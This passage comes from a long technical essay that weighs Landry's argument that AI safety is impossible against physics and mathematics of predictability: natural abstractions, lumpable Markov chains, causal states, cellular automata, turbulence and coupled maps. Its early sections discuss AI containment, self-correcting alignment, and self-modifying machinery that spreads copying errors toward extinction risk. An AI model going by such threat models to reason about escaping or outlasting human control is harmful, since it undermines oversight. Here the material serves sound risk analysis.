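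Roulette also suggests where such an argument might succeed. Suppose the casino accepts one bet on red for everything it owns. It now has a 49% chance of ruin and can't rely on averaging over a million spins. Small accidents matter when a few of them decide something large and permanent. The dispute is therefore about whether human survival is more like the casino's annual profit or the single bet. Landry's five claims are compatible with either, so they don't establish his conclusion, but defenders of natural abstractions can't just assume that small accidents average out for survival as they do for gas pressure.

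A more formal version could run into the same difficulty. Landry began working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of why AI cannot be contained. One critic who had read the proposal guessed that the result would resemble Rice's theorem and be only slightly relevant. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. But engineers can still prove that a particular program has the property, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind.

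### Robust concepts and incomplete models

The commenter who had proposed the goal thought that Ellen's reply missed the point. They used "natural abstraction" to mean a concept that keeps its meaning as a mind improves. They gave the example of a mind that uses the symbol $A$ for $1+1$. If it later decides that $A+1=4$, its arithmetic is broken, and someone could offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. A mind that is coming to understand the world better would be very unlikely to make such a change. The commenter expected concepts of real objects to be equally stable.

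Ellen largely accepted this, agreeing that agents which survive and gain power would tend to use natural abstractions. But he objected that these abstractions would still leave out features of the world that matter in the long run, just as the concept of a circle doesn't exactly match the shape of any real wheel.

How much that mismatch matters depends on the question and on the dynamics. Suppose a bicycle wheel with a radius of 35 centimetres is out by a tenth of a millimetre. A cyclist who measures distance by counting the wheel's turns, treating it as a perfect circle, will be wrong by at most about three metres after ten kilometres. The error grows only in proportion to the distance. An equally slight flaw in a billiard ball could ruin a shot, because each collision multiplies the error. Millidge's measure of leakiness gives a separate figure for each query, so the claim that natural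 abstractions are leaky is incomplete without a specified query.

Ellen was arguing that a model was incomplete, while the commenter was defending a concept as robust. A concept can be robust even if nobody can predict when it will apply. A ship's captain knows exactly what it means for everyone on board to reach port alive, and can tell afterwards whether they did, but can't forecast the waves three weeks ahead. A category that can only be applied afterwards is good enough for stating a goal or judging whether someone has achieved it. Many people in AI safety are interested in natural abstractions for this purpose, which the objection barely affects.

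To pursue a goal, though, an AI also has to judge which actions are more likely to achieve it. The commenter's plan to hand over the goal and step back depends on that ability too, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't guarantee it. Ellen was right to ask for a further argument. The commenter replied that a capable AI would be good at correcting its own errors and could take over keeping its successors aligned. Ellen asked how they could know the correction would be sufficient, and said the burden of proof was on anyone who claimed that engineers could remove a risk of extinction.

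That seems reasonable as a rule for deciding whether to build something dangerous, but it is less convincing as a defence of Ellen's claim that safety is impossible for every design. Another commenter, who debated him at length, thought he had shown at most that the problem might be unsolvable in practice. This commenter thought that some minds in some worlds would manage their side effects and others would not, and saw nothing in the argument that ruled out success in our world.

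### Petillo's psychohistorian and the bounds on chaos

Will Petillo, who has also written a summary of Landry's theory, presents the objection through a character from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, a mathematical science that predicts the course of civilisations, and uses it to steer the future of the galaxy with a few small interventions. His plan works because the accidents of individual lives cancel out across a huge population. The only real threat to it is the Mule, one person powerful enough to conquer half the galaxy.

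Petillo argues that a self-sustaining AI would be more like Seldon than like a puppet-master, because it could act on the world only through machinery that is itself part of the world. Many people instead imagine a powerful AI whose robots and factories do exactly what it intends. A self-sustaining AI would also lack Seldon's main advantage, since real accidents would not average out. Its models would keep going wrong in ways that no update could fix. Gentle interventions would be too weak to keep events on course, and forceful ones would have even larger unintended effects.

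Averaging works well when the parts of a system move almost independently and no single one contributes much to the total, as with gas molecules. People imitate one another, and some have far more influence than others, so social outcomes may average out less well. Petillo makes the stronger claim that an AI would meet disruptions like the Mule at every scale, but he offers this as an intuition and gives no measurements.

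One reader replied that chaos in complex systems is certain but bounded. Nobody can know what the weather in New York will be in a month, but it probably won't be a tornado, and it almost certainly won't be five hundred tornadoes at once. Builders can make structures that withstand practically any weather for a very long time. The reader thought a powerful AI could likewise build systems that stay within predictable limits. They conceded that an AI's rise to power would be harder to predict, but expected its final success to be "grossly overdetermined", meaning that many paths would lead to it.

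The reply identifies a way to be safe without forecasting. Let $R$ be the set of states that a system can reach and $S$ the set of states that we can tolerate. If

$$R \subseteq S$$

then it doesn't matter which state occurs. Chaotic motion is bounded by definition, but that ensures only that $R$ is limited, and it could still include states that would kill everyone. Buildings survive because engineers make $S$ wider than the range of the local weather.

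Petillo accepted that this was a real disagreement. He asked whether the bounds would stay narrow when an AI introduced a new technology, especially if the results then changed what the AI learned and valued. He added that his comparison was mainly about how much of the world an AI could control directly, and that chaos was a reason to expect trouble if it controlled little.

His question exposes a weakness in the comparison with weather. Engineers know what storms to expect because they have long records of a climate that changes slowly, and because a building has almost no effect on that climate. A new technology has no such record and may alter the range of possible outcomes. The laws of physics still set limits, but these are often too wide to be reassuring, since a law such as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines but still allows many kinds of disaster.

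However, surprises from new technology do not always involve chaos. In the 1930s, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer. The danger depended on how many tonnes people released, which is an ordinary high-level quantity. Nobody had predicted it earlier because nobody had considered that a refrigerant might affect ozone.

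Landry makes a related point about a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight. He imagines that one worker forgot the bolts because of a text message and that another skipped an inspection after a bad conversation that morning. He argues that deciding what a model should include is a different problem from making the model accurate, and that more layers of control do not solve the first problem. This concern is serious but separate from chaos. An inspector could have checked for the bolts without knowing about the text message, which nobody could have forecast.

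### When side effects feed back

The objection is hardest to answer when the side effects are large-scale, depend on details too small to measure, and change the system that produced them. Suppose a network of automated factories constantly revises the design of its own parts. A small copying error makes some control software spread slightly more readily from machine to machine. Nobody could have picked out this error beforehand from thousands of harmless ones. Once it has spread, it is easy to describe, and it lasts because the machines keep copying it. It also affects which later errors will spread.

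Landry's phrase about post-hoc categories is accurate in this case. No earlier summary of the factories would have contained the new variant, although it is a natural abstraction once it has appeared. Engineers' bounds for the old machinery might no longer apply. The outcome would resemble a single bet with the whole casino at stake, except that new bets would keep following.

If the chance of a disastrous variant were 1% in every year, independently of what had happened before, the chance of at least one would be 63% after a century and over 99% after five. Nobody could say when it would appear or what it would be, but its eventual arrival would be close to certain. Ellen's stronger conclusion would follow from this kind of reasoning, provided that the yearly risk did not fall too quickly. With a risk of $p_i$ in year $i$, the chance of never having a disaster is

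$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-p_i)$$

which stays above zero as long as no single year makes disaster certain and the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total could never exceed 2%, even over an infinite time.

The commenter who debated Ellen at length had something like the second case in mind. They suggested that a superintelligence could use so many redundant safeguards that nobody should expect a failure even on geological timescales. Ellen replied that redundancy works for things like aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect, but that learning machinery would keep changing in ways its original safeguards did not cover. They therefore disagree about how quickly the risk could fall in a system that never stops changing, and neither estimated that rate.

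## When a summary can predict its own future

Landry's point about after-the-fact categories is right about any summary whose later values keep depending on details it leaves out. If those details make no difference to its later values, the summary is closed: its future, or the probabilities of its future, depends only on its own present value. For a system whose present microstate $x_t$ fixes the probabilities of what comes next, a summary $M$ is closed if, for every microstate,

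$$P(M(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t) = P(M(x_{t+1}) \mid M(x_t))$$

Someone who knows the position of every particle can then forecast the summary no better than someone who knows only the summary.

A natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, concerns information that the parts of a system share, and it need not be closed. If the official who picks the colour for the stadium's screens has already listed the coming week's colours, today's colour isn't closed, because tomorrow's depends on the list. The time on a clock locked in the stadium's office is closed, because it determines the time the clock will show in an hour, but it isn't a natural latent of the screens, because nobody can work it out from them.

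Closure doesn't make a summary easy to forecast either. If the official throws a die each morning to pick the colour, the colour is closed, because nothing in the stadium improves on a one-in-six guess. Some closed summaries are themselves chaotic.

### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

Closure is easiest to check in a Markov chain with a small number of states. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step, and sort the states into groups. The groups form a Markov chain of their own, wherever the system starts, exactly when any two states $i$ and $i'$ in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group $G$:

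$$\sum_{j \in G} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \in G} p_{i'j}$$

Mathematicians call this condition strong lumpability.

Suppose a machine has a stopped state, B, and two running modes, A1 and A2, that look the same from outside. An observer groups A1 and A2 as A, "running". If the machine has a 0.1 chance of stopping in the next hour in either mode, the grouping is closed, and knowing the mode would not help the observer predict whether the machine will be running.

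Now suppose the chance of stopping is 0.1 in A1 and 0.3 in A2, and a machine that keeps running is equally likely to be in either mode an hour later. The starting mode now affects the chance of stopping, but only for the first hour. If the machine is still running after that, its chance of stopping in the following hour is 0.2, whichever mode it started in. On average, a machine that starts in A1 stops after 5.5 hours and one that starts in A2 stops after 4.5.

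The omitted detail matters for much longer if the machine never changes mode. If the odds between A1 and A2 start even and the machine is still running ten hours later, the probability that it is in A1 has risen to about 93%, and its chance of stopping in the next hour has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.115. An observer who remembers how long the machine has been running can therefore forecast better than one who knows only that it is running now.

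Some groupings give the right odds only for certain starting distributions, a property called weak lumpability. For example, the number of heads among the ten coins that all copy the leftmost one gives the right odds if all arrangements with the same count are equally likely. It does not give the right odds for each arrangement separately, so the grouping is not strongly lumpable. If someone intervenes and sets the count to five by turning the five leftmost coins heads up, the result will always be ten heads, although the odds based on the count alone are even.

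### What the omitted variables leave behind

Most summaries aren't exactly closed. In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed how to rewrite a system's exact equations in terms of a chosen summary. In schematic form,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = F(M(t)) + \int_0^t K(s, M(t-s))\, ds + \eta(t)$$

The first term depends on the summary's present value. The integral is a memory term, which depends on the summary's past values. The last term, $\eta(t)$, depends on the starting values of the variables that the summary leaves out. An observer who doesn't know those values has to treat $\eta(t)$ as random noise. The equation is exact, so it doesn't simplify the system, and all the difficulty of the original problem is now in $K$ and $\eta$.

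A system with one visible variable $m$ and one hidden variable $h$ shows where the terms come from. Suppose that at each step

$$m_{t+1} = a\,m_t + b\,h_t \qquad\qquad h_{t+1} = c\,m_t + d\,h_t$$

Substituting the second equation into the first, over and over, removes $h$ except for its starting value:

$$m_{t+1} = a\,m_t + bc\,(m_{t-1} + d\,m_{t-2} + d^2 m_{t-3} + \dots) + b\,d^{\,t} h_0$$

The memory term appears because $m$ influenced $h$ in the past and $h$ now influences $m$. If $d$ is 0.1, each step into the past counts for a tenth as much as the one after it, and the effect of $h_0$ soon becomes negligible. If $m$ also changes slowly, its last few values are almost equal to its present one, so we can absorb the memory term into the first term and treat $m$ as closed. If $d$ is 0.99, an old influence takes 69 steps to lose half its strength, so we can't treat $m$ as closed.

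The memory term is therefore negligible when the omitted variables change much faster than the summary. In the metre-long tube of still air, temperature differences take more than ten trillion times as long to even out as a molecule takes between collisions. In a chaotic system the noise doesn't die away as it does in the linear example, but if it fluctuates quickly, successive disturbances mostly cancel. The tube also holds so many molecules that the remaining noise is tiny. An engineer can forecast the temperatures from the present ones alone.

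Turbulent flow has no such gap between fast and slow. It contains eddies of every size over a wide range, and in the standard theory an eddy half as wide as another takes about 63% as long to turn over. Wherever a modeller sets the cutoff between the eddies to keep and those to drop, the largest dropped eddies change at nearly the same rate as the smallest kept ones. The memory and noise terms therefore matter, and the modeller has to approximate them.

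Chaos can by itself remove memory of the distant past. La Cour and Schieve proved in *Quasi Markovian behavior in mixing maps* that the group in which a mixing system starts eventually has no effect on its chances of moving from one group to another. But recent steps can still affect those chances.

The baker's transformation, which stretches a square of dough, cuts it and stacks the halves, has both kinds of summary. Suppose an observer records only whether a point in well-kneaded dough is to the left or right of a vertical line. If the line is in the middle, the point is equally likely to be on either side at the next step, whatever the record shows, so the summary is closed. If the line is a third of the way from the left edge, a point on the right has a 1/2 chance of being on the left at the next step if it was on the left one step earlier, but only a 1/6 chance if it was on the right.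 The earlier record therefore affects the prediction, so this summary is not closed, even though the dynamics are the same. La Cour and Schieve point out that groupings with no memory are exceptional and usually don't correspond to quantities of interest.

### Adding to a summary until it is closed

An observer who finds that the past still matters can put the useful part of the past into the summary. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others developed, gives a systematic way to do this. It puts two histories in the same group if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that might happen next:

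$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \quad \text{if} \quad P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}')$$

The groups are called causal states. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the information about the future. They always form a Markov chain, even if the original observations do not.

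Take the machine whose chance of stopping is 0.1 in mode A1 and 0.3 in A2, with the mode chosen afresh each hour. Suppose it always restarts in A1 after a repair, and each repair has a fixed chance of finishing in any hour. An observer who sees only "running" or "stopped" needs three causal states: stopped, just restarted, and running for longer. A just-restarted machine has a 0.1 chance of stopping in the next hour, and a longer-running one has a 0.2 chance. The rest of the machine's history doesn't improve the prediction.

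The number of causal states doesn't measure how random a process is. A series of fair coin flips has only one, because past flips don't change the odds of the next one. A signal that repeats red, green and amber in a fixed order has three, even though we can predict it perfectly once we have seen one light.

Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore used causal states to define a macrostate, the physicist's term for a high-level state of a system. In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), they group microstates by the quantities an observer can measure, then keep dividing the groups until they form a Markov process, in which the future groups can be predicted as well from the current group as from the full history of groups. The macrostates are the coarsest groups that meet this condition and are consistent with the measurements. The observer chooses what to measure, and the dynamics then determine the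 macrostates.

In the ten-coin example, the number of heads fails to predict its own future because it leaves out the face of the leftmost coin. Adding that face gives a closed summary with 20 possible values, compared with 1,024 microstates. Other summaries need far more added to them. To forecast with certainty which half of the baker's square a point will be in at every later step, an observer who knows the current half would have to add all the infinitely many digits of the point's position. To forecast only the odds, the observer needs to add nothing, because the current half is already a closed summary.

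### Prediction, control and computation

Rosas and colleagues compare three ways in which a high-level process $Z$, computed from a microscopic process $X$, can be self-contained. They start with an example from software. When a computer runs $c = a + b$, the value of $c$ depends on the values of $a$ and $b$, not on what individual electrons are doing.

A process has informational closure when its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does:

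$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

For ten coins thrown at random, the initial count shares about 0.08 bits of information with the final count, while the full initial arrangement shares 1 bit with it. The count therefore falls short of informational closure by about 0.92 bits.

To define causal closure, Rosas and colleagues build two sets of causal states for predicting $Z$, one from $Z$'s past and one from $X$'s past. The process is causally closed if the two sets match one to one. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, so a summary that can't be improved as a predictor also contains every distinction that affects its future.

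Both sets of "causal" states come from observed probabilities, which don't always show what an intervention would do. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Rosas and colleagues accept that their condition guarantees the results of interventions only if $X$ includes everything relevant, and otherwise gives a best guess about causes. If the description is complete and the intervention leaves the rules unchanged, setting a closed summary to a given value will produce the forecast result, however the details are arranged.

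Computational closure is a weaker condition, requiring only that the causal states of $Z$ be groups of the causal states of $X$, so that the high-level process carries out a self-contained part of the computation. Any closed summary of the present microstate satisfies it, but the reverse isn't true. Rosas and colleagues connect both conditions to lumpability. Grouping causal states gives informational and causal closure if the groups are strongly lumpable, but may give only computational closure if they are weakly lumpable. Computational closure can then fail if the system is away from its long-run distribution.

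They also show why counting closed summaries isn't enough. A component that is pure noise is closed, even though its past doesn't help predict its future. Their scheme therefore treats it as equivalent to a constant, and treats two copies of the same process as one. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, finds it unclear how these closures relate to novelty, another way to define emergence. That is a fair question about the definition, but it doesn't affect whether a closed summary can predict its own future.

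Finding closed summaries is a more serious difficulty. Even a system with ten states has 115,975 possible groupings, and that number grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Rosas and colleagues suggest applying existing algorithms for lumpable Markov chains to the causal states. This helps once researchers know the causal states, but for something like an economy, they would first have to estimate those states from limited data.

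### Exact summaries of cellular automata

For very simple systems, researchers can search for closed summaries by brute force. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update together in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a rule sets the next colour for each of eight combinations, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Some rules lead to a fixed or repeating pattern, and others keep producing patterns that look random.

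In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to summarise all 256. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and looked for a function $P$ that replaces each block with a single symbol, losing some information in the process. They accepted $P$ only if the symbols followed a rule $g$ of their own:

$$P\big(f^N(x_1, x_2, x_3)\big) = g\big(P(x_1), P(x_2), P(x_3)\big)$$

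Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are any three neighbouring blocks, and $f^N$ gives the middle block after $N$ steps of the original rule. The equation means that running the automaton and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the simpler rule. The equation must hold exactly for every starting row.

Rule 146 shows how such a summary can work even when the underlying behaviour is chaos-like and the patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. This happens because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step before. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate, and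 a forecaster can work out exactly when each will disappear.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, their longer paper of 2006, shows that changing a few cells under rule 146 can alter the pattern over an ever wider area. But if this doesn't initially change the block colours that summarise the pattern, it never affects them later. This is a counterexample to any general claim that summaries of such systems can only describe what has already happened.

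This is a modest counterexample, though, because the summary soon consists almost entirely of white blocks, while the cells underneath continue to form complicated patterns that the summary doesn't describe. If each cell starts black or white at random, one block in eight is black at first, one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a single lane, has a more useful summary. A black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. For blocks of two cells, it is enough to count the cars. Counts of zero, one and two roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. For longer blocks, the arrangement of the cars also matters. The closed summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for blocks of ten needs 21 states, compared with eleven possible counts and 1,024 possible arrangements.

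Altogether, Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they had found no summaries for these only because they lacked the computing power. They had checked every two-colour summary only for blocks of up to four cells, because there are 65,534 for blocks of four and about four billion for blocks of five.

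In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search to blocks of seven by abandoning a candidate as soon as part of it failed. They found 56 new cases in which one elementary rule summarises another, all using blocks of five or six. The list may still be incomplete, because they had no way to prove that blocks larger than seven would yield nothing.

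The figure of 240 also overstates how many summaries are useful. Rule 110 counts as a success partly because it never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. If $P$ maps that sequence to black and every other block of five to white, the summary is entirely white from the first step onwards. The forecast is correct, but we learn from it only that one sequence will never appear. Another summary of rule 110 uses blocks of six and merges just two of the 64 possible blocks.

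Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that almost every cellular automaton has a summary at a large enough scale. A rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but a short program can generate that table from the original rule. In their experiments, rules with short descriptions were much more likely to have summaries. They present this link as a conjecture with numerical support. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that some summary exists. As they put it, the system determines which summaries are valid, and people can choose only among those.

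### What computational irreducibility rules out

Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the numbering of the 256 rules, conjectured that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible. To find the state of such a system after a million steps, one has to run it for a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. He suggested that this is why scientists have so much trouble with complex systems. Landry similarly argues that the only way to find out what the world will do is to run the whole computation.

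Irreducibility and chaos are different obstacles. Chaos limits forecasters who don't know the exact starting state, while irreducibility limits even those who do. The baker's transformation is chaotic but reducible. Anyone who knows all the binary digits of a point's starting position can tell which half it will be in after a million steps by reading digit 1,000,001.

If a system is irreducible, nobody can find a drastically faster way to compute its exact state in general, but smaller savings are possible. Natal and Al-saadi (2025), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, showed how to speed up every one-dimensional cellular automaton, including rule 30, by working out several steps in advance and storing the results in a table. This reduces the time needed to reach step $n$ from about $n^2$ to about $n^2/\log n$, but uses a great deal of memory. They estimate that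 a table covering 27 steps at once would take up 4.5 petabytes and overtake ordinary optimised code after about 60 years. Irreducibility rules out the kind of shortcut that exists for rules with a nested pattern, such as rule 90, where the time needed to find the colour of one cell grows only with $\log n$.

As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew when they wrote, rule 110 was the only elementary rule that had been proved irreducible. The proof relies on the fact that rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. No procedure can therefore answer every question about what the automaton will eventually do, such as whether a given pattern will die out. But given enough time, anyone can answer a question about a fixed number of steps by running the rule.

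Some summaries of a system can be predicted even when its full state is irreducible. Among the elementary rules, the only proven example in the 2004 paper was the trivial summary of rule 110. The 2006 paper adds a better example, a 14-colour automaton that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that, for one way of completing its rule table, this automaton has a four-colour summary in which every cell keeps its colour. The summary records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, because scientists seldom need every detail.

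Rule 30 is the hardest case for that conclusion. It was among the 16 rules with no known summary, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) remarks that the large-scale approach doesn't seem to reveal much about it. But its probabilities can be simple. Under rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Reversing a fair coin leaves it fair, so if the row starts as independent fair coin flips, it remains so at every later step. We can therefore work out, without running the rule, that the chance of exactly five black cells among ten neighbouring ones is about 25% after a million steps, the same as at the start.

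## Large-scale outcomes decided by small accidents

A forecaster can ignore everything that a closed summary leaves out. With most summaries, though, some omitted detail can grow until it changes the summary's later value. Physicists have studied this process, called amplification, most closely in moving air and water.

### A horizon that precision cannot extend

In an ordinary chaotic system, a better measurement always extends the forecast a little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this stops being true in some fluids. He concluded that, within a fixed time, two almost identical states of a flow with eddies of many sizes would become as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect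 and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz's talk about a butterfly in Brazil was about this result, not the better-known chaos of his 1963 paper.

The argument relies on small eddies being faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a constant rate $\varepsilon$ per kilogram of fluid. An eddy of width $\ell$ then has a speed of about $(\varepsilon \ell)^{1/3}$, so it turns over in a time

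$$\tau(\ell) \approx \frac{\ell}{(\varepsilon \ell)^{1/3}} = \varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

Suppose that an error in eddies of one width takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast for eddies twice as wide. If the last and slowest step takes a time $\tau$, the step before it takes $2^{-2/3}$ times as long, or about 63%, and so on down to the smallest eddies. However small the initial error, the total is at most

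$$T = \tau\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) = \frac{\tau}{1-2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

If the slowest step takes a week, the horizon is about 19 days. The last ten steps, in which the error spreads from eddies a thousandth as wide as the largest up to the largest themselves, take 99% of that time. A forecaster who had already measured every eddy down to that size would extend the horizon by only about four and a half hours by measuring all the smaller ones perfectly. Palmer illustrates the idea with steps that each take half as long as the step after it, which makes the total twice the slowest step.

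If every step took the same time, each halving of the smallest measured width would add another full step, and the result would be the ordinary horizon. Aircraft measurements that Gregory Nastrom and Kenneth Gage published in the 1980s suggest that the two-thirds law fits wind patterns up to a few hundred kilometres wide, but that turnover times depend much less on size in the largest weather systems. The factor of 2.7 is therefore only a rough guide to how far ahead we can forecast a storm.

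Air also has a smallest eddy, because viscosity smooths out anything smaller. Near the ground, such an eddy is typically about half a millimetre across and turns over in about 0.02 seconds. Errors at that scale grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, so the limit isn't absolute. But if an error there took ten turnover times to grow by a factor of $e$, a thousandfold improvement in precision would add less than a second and a half to the forecast. Palmer says nobody knows whether a finite horizon is a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved million-dollar problems.

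### Molecular noise and the butterfly

Even a perfect measurement of the wind would leave out the random motion of the air's molecules. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether this motion alone could make large eddies unpredictable. For the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, the parameter that sets the strength of this molecular noise in the equations is only about $10^{-39}$ in the flow's natural units.

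Nobody can simulate the full equations for such a flow, because its Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity, is about 200 million, and the best simulations at the time reached about 500. Bandak and colleagues instead used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of a given size by one complex number. Each number interacts with those for neighbouring sizes. Every run started from exactly the same state, and only the molecular noise differed.

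The runs first diverged at the smallest scales, and the differences then spread upwards. For eddies wider than about ten centimetres, the time before they became unpredictable was

$$t \approx 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

which is fairly close to the estimate from Lorenz's series. With their figures for the lower atmosphere, this is about 10 seconds for an eddy a metre across and about 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. At the scale they examined most closely, the final differences between runs were four to five orders of magnitude larger than the noise could produce directly. But the probabilities approached the same distribution for both kinds of noise that they tried. So the noise made each run unpredictable, but a forecaster who knew that distribution could still state the odds.

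Physicists call this effect spontaneous stochasticity, meaning randomness that remains even in the limit where viscosity and noise both go to zero. *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025) argues for taking the two to zero together, because without noise the numerical solutions don't appear to approach any single flow as the Reynolds number rises. In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) used a model closer to real fluids. It keeps the form of the three-dimensional equations but includes only a sparse set of wavelengths, and the large scales again remained random.

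The evidence for real air is still indirect. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) cites molecular simulations as evidence that thermal noise affects the smallest eddies, but shell models as evidence that the effect spreads to the largest. Eyink and Goldenfeld add in *Beyond chaos* (2025) that experimenters have looked for a related effect, in which particles start close together but their later separation doesn't depend on their initial one. The results so far are inconclusive.

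The atmospheric scientists Roger Pielke Sr., Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng reject the popular claim that a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas. They argue that molecular viscosity turns the energy of such a small disturbance into heat before the disturbance can grow. Shen and his colleagues also object that Lorenz's 1969 model is linear and therefore a poor guide to real turbulence.

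The objection about linearity is much weaker now, because direct simulations of turbulent flow have confirmed that errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as Eyink and Goldenfeld report. The objection about viscosity is partly right. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) examines disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies. Viscosity can first shrink these disturbances by several orders of magnitude. If the equations are exactly deterministic, what remains always grows exponentially eventually. But in a real fluid, the disturbance may become too small to distinguish from thermal noise.

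If Bandak and colleagues are right, the noise that might drown out a butterfly's flap is enough to make the large eddies unpredictable. The flap would still change which molecules collide. Errors in air grow so quickly that, within nanoseconds, the nearby molecules would be moving quite differently than they would have without the flap. The exact weather some weeks later would therefore probably be different too. But nobody could predict how, and knowing about the flap wouldn't change the forecast probability of a tornado.

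### When averages are chaotic too

An eddy contains a vast number of molecules, yet averaging over them doesn't make its path predictable. Researchers can study how this happens in a simpler system, the globally coupled map. It consists of $N$ units, each with a value $x_i$. At every step, each unit applies a chaotic rule $f$ to its own value and then moves part of the way towards the average of the results:

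$$x_i(t+1) = (1-c)\,f(x_i(t)) + \frac{c}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j(t))$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the coupling, and the high-level summary is the average value, $m(t)$.

Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, in *Macroscopic chaos in globally coupled maps*, found that the average over all units can behave in different ways while the individual units remain chaotic. With some settings it stays constant apart from fluctuations of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, as we might expect from a large number $N$ of independent units. In one such system of 10,000 units, the difference between the averages of two runs settled at about that size, whether it started at 0.15 or at one millionth. With other settings the average followed a regular cycle, and with still others it was chaotic too.

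Averages become chaotic because the units aren't independent. They all respond to the same average, so a change in it pushes all of them at once, and the effects don't cancel out. The fast and slow growth rates that Falasco and colleagues describe come from a system like this. The fast rate was about 0.17 per step, which doubles an error every four steps. The slow rate, for errors well above $1/\sqrt{N}$, was about 0.007 per step, which doubles an error about every 100 steps. Shibata and Kaneko's *Collective Chaos* reports a similar gap between fast and slow rates for units that weren't all identical.

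The average is also an incomplete summary of such a system. When Cencini and colleagues plotted each value of $m$ against the previous one, the points seemed to lie on a single curve, but a rule fitted to that curve wrongly implied that errors should shrink. At higher magnification the curve had a fine structure, so a forecaster would need other quantities besides the average, such as the spread of the units.

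The growth rate of an error therefore depends on its size. If an error of size $\delta$ grows at a rate $\lambda(\delta)$, the time it takes to reach a tolerated size $\Delta$ is roughly

$$T \approx \int_{\delta}^{\Delta} \frac{d\delta'}{\delta'\,\lambda(\delta')}$$

When $\lambda$ is constant, this gives the ordinary logarithmic horizon. In turbulence, $\lambda$ is proportional to $\delta^{-2}$, where $\delta$ is an error in velocity, and the integral stays finite even if the initial error shrinks to zero. In the coupled maps, a system of a million units has its crossover near 0.001. Reducing an error in the average from that size to a millionth would add only about 40 steps to the forecast, but the error would then take more than 300 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.01.

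Microscopic chaos doesn't always make high-level quantities chaotic. *Observable Lyapunov Exponents for Globally Coupled Maps in the Mean-Field Limit* (Ahmad and Tanzi, 2026) proves that errors in averages shrink near a steady state for a class of weakly coupled chaotic units. The proof lets the number of units go to infinity before time does, and Ahmad and Tanzi note that the opposite order would probably give a different answer. The result doesn't cover strongly coupled units.

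### Small differences among the planets

A chaotic part of a system can also disturb a regular part so weakly that the effect doesn't matter for a long time. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterizazion of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give the example of a small asteroid on a chaotic path among planets that would otherwise move regularly. We can predict the planets further ahead than the asteroid because its pull on them is so weak. But that pull makes the combined system chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent, so a naive use of the horizon formula would suggest the same limit for both.

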